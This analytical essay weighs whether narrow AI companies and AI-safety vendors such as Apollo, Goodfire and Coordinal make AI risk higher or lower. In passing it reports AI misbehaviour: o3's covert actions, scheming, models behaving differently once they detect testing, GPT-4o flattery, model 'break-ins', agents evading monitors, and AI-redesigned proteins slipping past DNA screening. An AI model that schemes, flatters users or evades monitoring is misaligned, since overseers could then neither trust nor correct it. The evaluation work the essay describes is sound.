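Some critics argue that every AI startup is harmful because its success draws more investment into AI. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for a company like Suno or Midjourney, and it is unclear whether the effect is harmful. A popular music generator may make investors more interested in AI generally, but the money they put into it cannot also go to OpenAI.

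The largest investors in frontier companies have other reasons to invest. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services and about $114.5 billion on Google's. Amazon and Google would probably want such a large customer even if nobody used AI to make music.

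A narrow company may contribute more to frontier AI through the staff it trains, because very few people can improve the best models. Drago recounts that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was refused, and reportedly had to add $500 million. A narrow company that teaches engineers to train large models adds to this small group, and some of them may later join a frontier company. Until they leave, the narrow company keeps them away from frontier work. Which effect is larger depends on what they learn and how long they stay. Spending ten years on the safety of driverless taxis probably does more to keep an engineer out of frontier work than spending two years training general coding agents.

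### Dangerous specialised models

A narrow AI company can still raise the risk if its system is itself dangerous. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that people who look only at AGI may overlook harm that could come sooner. AI progress has been uneven, so a system could be far better than people in one dangerous field and mediocre in all others. A skilled person who wanted to make a biological weapon might need only a powerful biological model. The article accepts that some risks, such as loss of control, depend on AGI.

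Several of its other examples are not evidence against narrow companies. It mentions translators who have lost work, but general models do most of the translating. It also mentions GPT-4o's tendency to flatter users, which may have contributed to several suicides, but GPT-4o is a general model from a frontier company. Biology is the best example because many research groups and companies build models for that field alone.

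Biological design models learn from genetic sequences or protein structures and can propose new ones. Researchers use them to look for medicines and vaccines, but the same knowledge could help someone do harm. Companies that make DNA to order therefore use software to screen for dangerous requests.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this screening software could recognise harmful proteins after AI tools had redesigned them. The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. The software missed many of the new designs. Before publishing, the researchers helped the developers improve it, and the improved versions caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The researchers also restricted access to the most sensitive details.

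The study supports both sides. AI had opened a gap in an important safeguard, and some designs still got through after the repair. But the researchers found the gap before anyone is known to have used it, and they narrowed it without stopping useful research. The repair protects people only where DNA suppliers use the software.

Developers can also limit what a model learns. Evo 2's developers trained the 2025 model on DNA from across the tree of life but left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. As they intended, the model performed poorly on such viruses in tests but remained useful for much other biology. This protection is weaker when anyone can download a model, because its developers cannot control what others do with it.

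Both safeguards show why specialised systems may be easier to make safe. Testers know better what to look for in a biological model than in a general one, and developers can leave out dangerous data without ruining the product. A specialised model also has no goals or plans unless someone builds it into an agent. Anyone using it to do harm would still have to physically make what it designs, which gives DNA suppliers and laboratories a chance to intervene.

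Narrow AI systems may be easier to regulate, but current laws mostly don't cover them. The strictest rules in California's SB 53, for example, apply only to large developers whose models took far more computing power to train than AlphaFold did. Lowering the computing threshold enough to include AlphaFold would also cover a huge number of harmless models. A better rule for biology would depend on what a model can do and who can use it.

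The size of the danger is also uncertain. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people without causing extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Even a small chance of something worse would matter more than the minute by which a startup's fees might speed up AGI. A biology company could therefore barely speed up AGI and still be among the most dangerous narrow companies.

### Which narrow companies pass

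The favourable claim is strongest for companies like Suno, Midjourney and Waymo. Their products do little or none of an AI researcher's work, and their systems give nobody a realistic way to cause mass deaths. They still use investment and skilled staff, but it is unclear whether this helps or hinders the frontier companies. If none of this changes, their net effect on safety is probably close to zero, so their benefits to customers can make them good for the world.

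A small company that rents a general model to search legal documents or scientific papers also passes, because the fees it pays are tiny and a frontier company could easily replace them. It would need a new assessment if AI developers became its main customers or if it began selling its records as training data. Drug design companies pass the acceleration test, but they also have to control who can use their most capable models and check those models for dangerous abilities.

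Coding tools like Cursor may raise the risk. They speed up the work that produces better AI, and frontier companies have good reasons to buy them or compete with them. If faster progress towards AGI raises the risk, then Mechanize does too, because its business is to speed up that progress. Other suppliers of training environments have much the same effect even if they don't aim to speed up progress towards AGI, though each is easier to replace than the industry as a whole.

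The most important condition for not raising the risk is that a company's products and data do not help anyone build more capable general AI. A narrow product makes this more likely but does not guarantee it. Companies whose systems could cause mass deaths also need effective safeguards. Both conditions must still hold if the company changes owners.

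## Can a company that sells AI safety be net positive?

Some narrow AI companies sell safety products or services. They test models for dangerous behaviour, study what happens inside them, protect them from attackers or monitor AI agents at work. Such a company trains no frontier models and has little path to AGI of its own, but its customers may include frontier companies. It lowers the risk if it makes those customers' AI safer than it would otherwise be, and if this benefit outweighs any risk it adds by helping them move faster.

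### The case for selling safety

Apollo Research, which worked with OpenAI to reduce covert actions by the model o3, became a public benefit corporation in January 2026. Directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its research and tests was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. In *The case for AGI safety products*, published at the same time, its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argued more broadly for products that earn a profit and also make very capable AI meaningfully safer.

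Hobbhahn's argument depends mostly on whether work for ordinary customers carries over to dangerous AI. He expects some of it will, because he thinks AGI will be a scaled-up version of current systems. Some everyday problems also resemble catastrophic ones. For example, access controls that stop a dishonest employee from reaching sensitive files also restrict an AI agent with goals its developers never intended. He says people who expect safety to depend mainly on new theory should not accept his argument.

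Money is another reason to start a company. Hobbhahn expected an organisation could usefully spend $10–100 million on computing power for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027, and he thinks investors provide such sums faster than donors. A company can also learn from its sales within days, whereas a nonprofit waits 3–12 months between fundraising rounds, according to Carol, main author of an Effective Altruism Forum essay on choosing between the two. A grantmaker replied that donations might soon become much more plentiful, and the pledges of Anthropic shares make this plausible.

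A product can sell well without making a catastrophe less likely. Hobbhahn therefore doubts that purely commercial firms would do this work well. They would respond to failures that customers had already suffered, but a catastrophe has to be prevented before the first one happens.

### Apollo, Goodfire and Gray Swan

Apollo Research's main product, Watcher, monitors coding agents and blocks dangerous actions, such as deleting a company's code or leaking its data. Any business that uses Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex can install it. According to Apollo's *Announcing Watcher Live*, it catches 93% of severe failures, wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless actions and adds 3–5% to the cost of running an agent. If Apollo's own figures hold up in use, Watcher would still miss 7 in every 100 severe failures, and an agent that took 10,000 harmless actions could set off up to 100 false alarms. Catching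 accidental failures also would not show that Watcher could stop a model that was trying to evade it.

Apollo has also tested the frontier companies' own monitors. In September 2026, it attacked the automatic reviewer in Codex and found vulnerabilities, which it is working with OpenAI to fix, according to Apollo Research's *From Research to Product*. Apollo had already run a pilot with Anthropic.

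The o3 study is the company's best-known evidence that its work affects safety. The main doubt about that result was that the model recognised when it was being tested, which is becoming more common. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that the rate rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness. The tests that companies sell may therefore become less reliable as models improve.

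Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, agreed in November 2026 to place researchers at OpenAI to analyse models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the researchers will work on debugging and alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish them. Fixing a fault during training could make a model safer, more capable or both, so the safety benefit depends on which faults Goodfire finds.

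Gray Swan combines computer security with red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. *Safetywashing* suggests that resistance to jailbreaks is a relatively good measure of such a company's work, because an improvement is less likely to come just from a larger model.

### Doing the frontier companies' homework

*What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, a post by someone at Coordinal Research, reports the objection that companies selling tests are "doing the homework for the labs". If OpenAI would have run the same tests itself, an outside tester only saves it money and staff time, which it can use for capability research.

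Apollo Research replies that detecting scheming, in which a model hides that it is pursuing goals of its own, requires different skills from training models. An outside team can build those skills and use them at several developers. Apollo accepts that this works only if outside assessments become normal practice and don't depend on one company's cooperation.

The summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models support Apollo's argument. Frontier companies leave some of this work undone even when they have the money and staff to do it.

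### Lending them credibility

A respected tester can also make a company look safer than it is. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative about a model in other settings. Redwood Research has argued that current tests do not strongly support some of the reassuring conclusions Anthropic and METR draw from them.

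OpenAI especially needed credibility in November 2026. California had just sued it over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a loss of control, ITPro reported. OpenAI then announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and another evaluator, Transluce. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports.

The terms give Apollo some independence. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for their conclusions, but it may not remove anything just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals limit its conclusions. But it may speak only to employees OpenAI selects, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Sam Altman's promise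 to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Evaluators had to bargain over such terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that in early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

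Payment creates another conflict of interest. Apollo Research promises in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) not to accept payment that depends on the result, or separate grants and investments from companies it evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. But even a fixed fee can influence a tester who hopes for another contract from the same customer.

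The problem is worse when an evaluator also sells something else to the company it assesses. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work, although the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Apollo would fail that standard if OpenAI became a major customer for Watcher.

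### Tools that make AI easier to use

In the comments on *The case for AGI safety products*, someone who was thinking of building safety monitors pointed out that businesses may use less AI because it is unreliable. A monitor that catches mistakes would let them use more, so frontier companies would earn more. *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), a marketing piece from Apollo Research, supports this. It describes agents as too unreliable to run unsupervised at scale, and human attention as the bottleneck. Gwern's reasoning about human supervisors implies that a monitor that replaced their checking would remove a limit on how much AI can speed up the work.

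Hobbhahn replied that monitors probably make AI more useful to businesses but are unlikely to push the frontier, which hundreds of employees already work on full time. This does not address the point about revenue, but for a small supplier that effect is tiny. If Watcher led customers to spend an extra $10 million a year on Claude, Anthropic's spending would happen about two hours sooner, at the rate calculated above for customers' fees. A monitor that frontier companies used to automate their own research would be more worrying.

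Some safety founders think that caution about capabilities costs more than it saves. An author of *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, an essay from the consultancy AE Studio, guessed that voluntary restraint slows capability research by at most 5% but probably halves safety progress. A simple ratio shows what that would mean:

**change in safety research finished before AGI = change in its speed ÷ change in the speed of capability research**

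With these guesses, the result is 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53. AGI would arrive slightly later, but with about half as much safety research done. Restraint helps on this measure only if it slows capability research by a larger percentage than safety research. The author gave no data for either number. AE Studio also hoped to launch safety startups itself. The ratio leaves out the extra time restraint would give governments.

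### Drifting towards what pays

Hobbhahn himself worries about "getting pulled sideways". A company may start by selling safety tests, then learn that frontier companies will pay more for capability tests or training environments. At least one environment supplier gets far more requests for training than for measurement. Hobbhahn also warns that founders can nearly always find a reason why the profitable choice will help safety later, for example by paying for more safety research. The reason is sometimes true, which makes self-deception harder to notice.

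He relies mainly on founders who care about the mission. OpenAI and Anthropic had such founders too, and both loosened their safety rules under competitive pressure. Nonprofits can also drift towards work that pleases donors or gets published. But a nonprofit that publishes useless papers mostly wastes money, whereas a company that switches to selling training environments speeds up AI development.

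One commenter advised founders to first build whatever sells, then return to safety with more money and a larger team. That might work if the first product is harmless, the founder still wants to return to safety after a year or more of success, and the investors agree.

### Coordinal Research

Coordinal Research is a harder case than a testing company because it set out to automate research, which frontier companies also want to do. Its founders, Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau, were building a system that could take a research plan, write the code, run the experiments and report the results. They meant it for alignment research, but the same steps would also help make AI more capable.

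When Coordinal Research planned to be a nonprofit, it proposed to keep its system for speeding up research private, give access only to vetted alignment researchers, and publish their results but not the tools that produced them. Its net effect could have depended on whether these restrictions worked. If the system doubled the speed of safety research alone, twice as much of it would be finished before AGI. If everyone used the system and all AI research became twice as fast, AGI would arrive in half the time, with the same amount of safety research finished as without the system.

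The founders then chose to be for-profit because they doubted donors would give enough money. Mehta told donors their contributions had become an agreement for future shares. A for-profit company had more reason to widen access, since alignment researchers are a small market compared with everyone else who would pay for automated research.

In early 2026, Mehta spent about $30,000 in a month raising the system's average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, from 0.547 to 1.624. That improvement is good for automated safety research, but a team working on capabilities would want it too.

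Coordinal wound down before anyone could see whether its restrictions would last. By Mehta's account, Claude Code and similar products had come to include many of the features he built, and a funder turned down his $1 million budget. He also found that investors mainly wanted security software, and that founders had to give up much of their safety vision to raise large sums. Coordinal probably did little to speed up AI or make it safer, because the frontier companies were automating research anyway.

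### Ownership rules that limit drift

Public benefit status is the usual safeguard, but a weak one. Carol, who favours for-profit companies in many cases, admits that there are few legal means to make them put the public benefit first, though the status gives directors some protection from investors. *AI Governance*, by the investment firm Variant, goes further and argues that the status alone "barely binds the company to its mission". OpenAI and Anthropic have the same status, and it did not stop either from joining the race to build frontier AI.

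Apollo has added "mission directors" to its board. They are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. They get the third and sixth seats, which would give them one vote in three on the current three-seat board and two in six once it has six seats. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027*. The other directors could outvote the mission directors unless Apollo's rules also provide a veto, but a mission director can still question a decision before it is final.

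Another approach is to limit how much the owners can gain. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money. The cap, since abandoned, was meant to keep profit from encouraging risky decisions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. The proposed option to buy a startup for $1 billion has a similar purpose. But when a participant in the April 2025 discussion compared the option to OpenAI's cap, the person who proposed the option replied that the cap had the opposite effect because it encouraged OpenAI to reach it.

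Suppose investors pay $10 million for a tenth of a safety company, which values it at $100 million, and their share stays at a tenth. Their stake would then be worth:

| Later value of the company | No limit | Return capped at 100 times | Option to buy at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
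| $10 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| $60 billion | $6 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |

These investors still gain from every increase up to $10 billion under the cap, but only up to $1 billion under the option. The cap leaves in place their existing incentive to aim for 100 times their money, though it doesn't add a new one. A cap of 10 times would end their gains at the same point as the option. The option also applies to founders, whereas a cap on investors' returns may not.

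The difference could change what a company does. Suppose a company worth $800 million can bet everything on building general coding agents, with an even chance of becoming worth $4 billion or nothing. The bet is worth $2 billion on average, so the owners gain from taking it if their returns have no limit or the 100-times cap. With the option, they would get at most $1 billion if the bet succeeded, or $500 million on average, so they would do better to keep the existing business.

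Such options can find buyers. Hypercall, a trading blog, describes SpaceX's deal with Cursor as an option, although its $60 billion price did little to discourage growth. The holder of a $1 billion option might even pay the founders to keep growing, so a foundation committed to safety would be a better holder than a frontier company. The startup might still struggle to raise money, because venture capital funds depend on a few enormous successes. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* notes that very high potential profits are traditionally considered vital for attracting capital and staff.

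The option also does nothing to discourage drift at lower valuations. A safety company worth $50 million could become 20 times as valuable by switching to training environments before it reached the limit. A contract that let an independent foundation veto either that switch or a sale to a frontier company would address the problem more directly.
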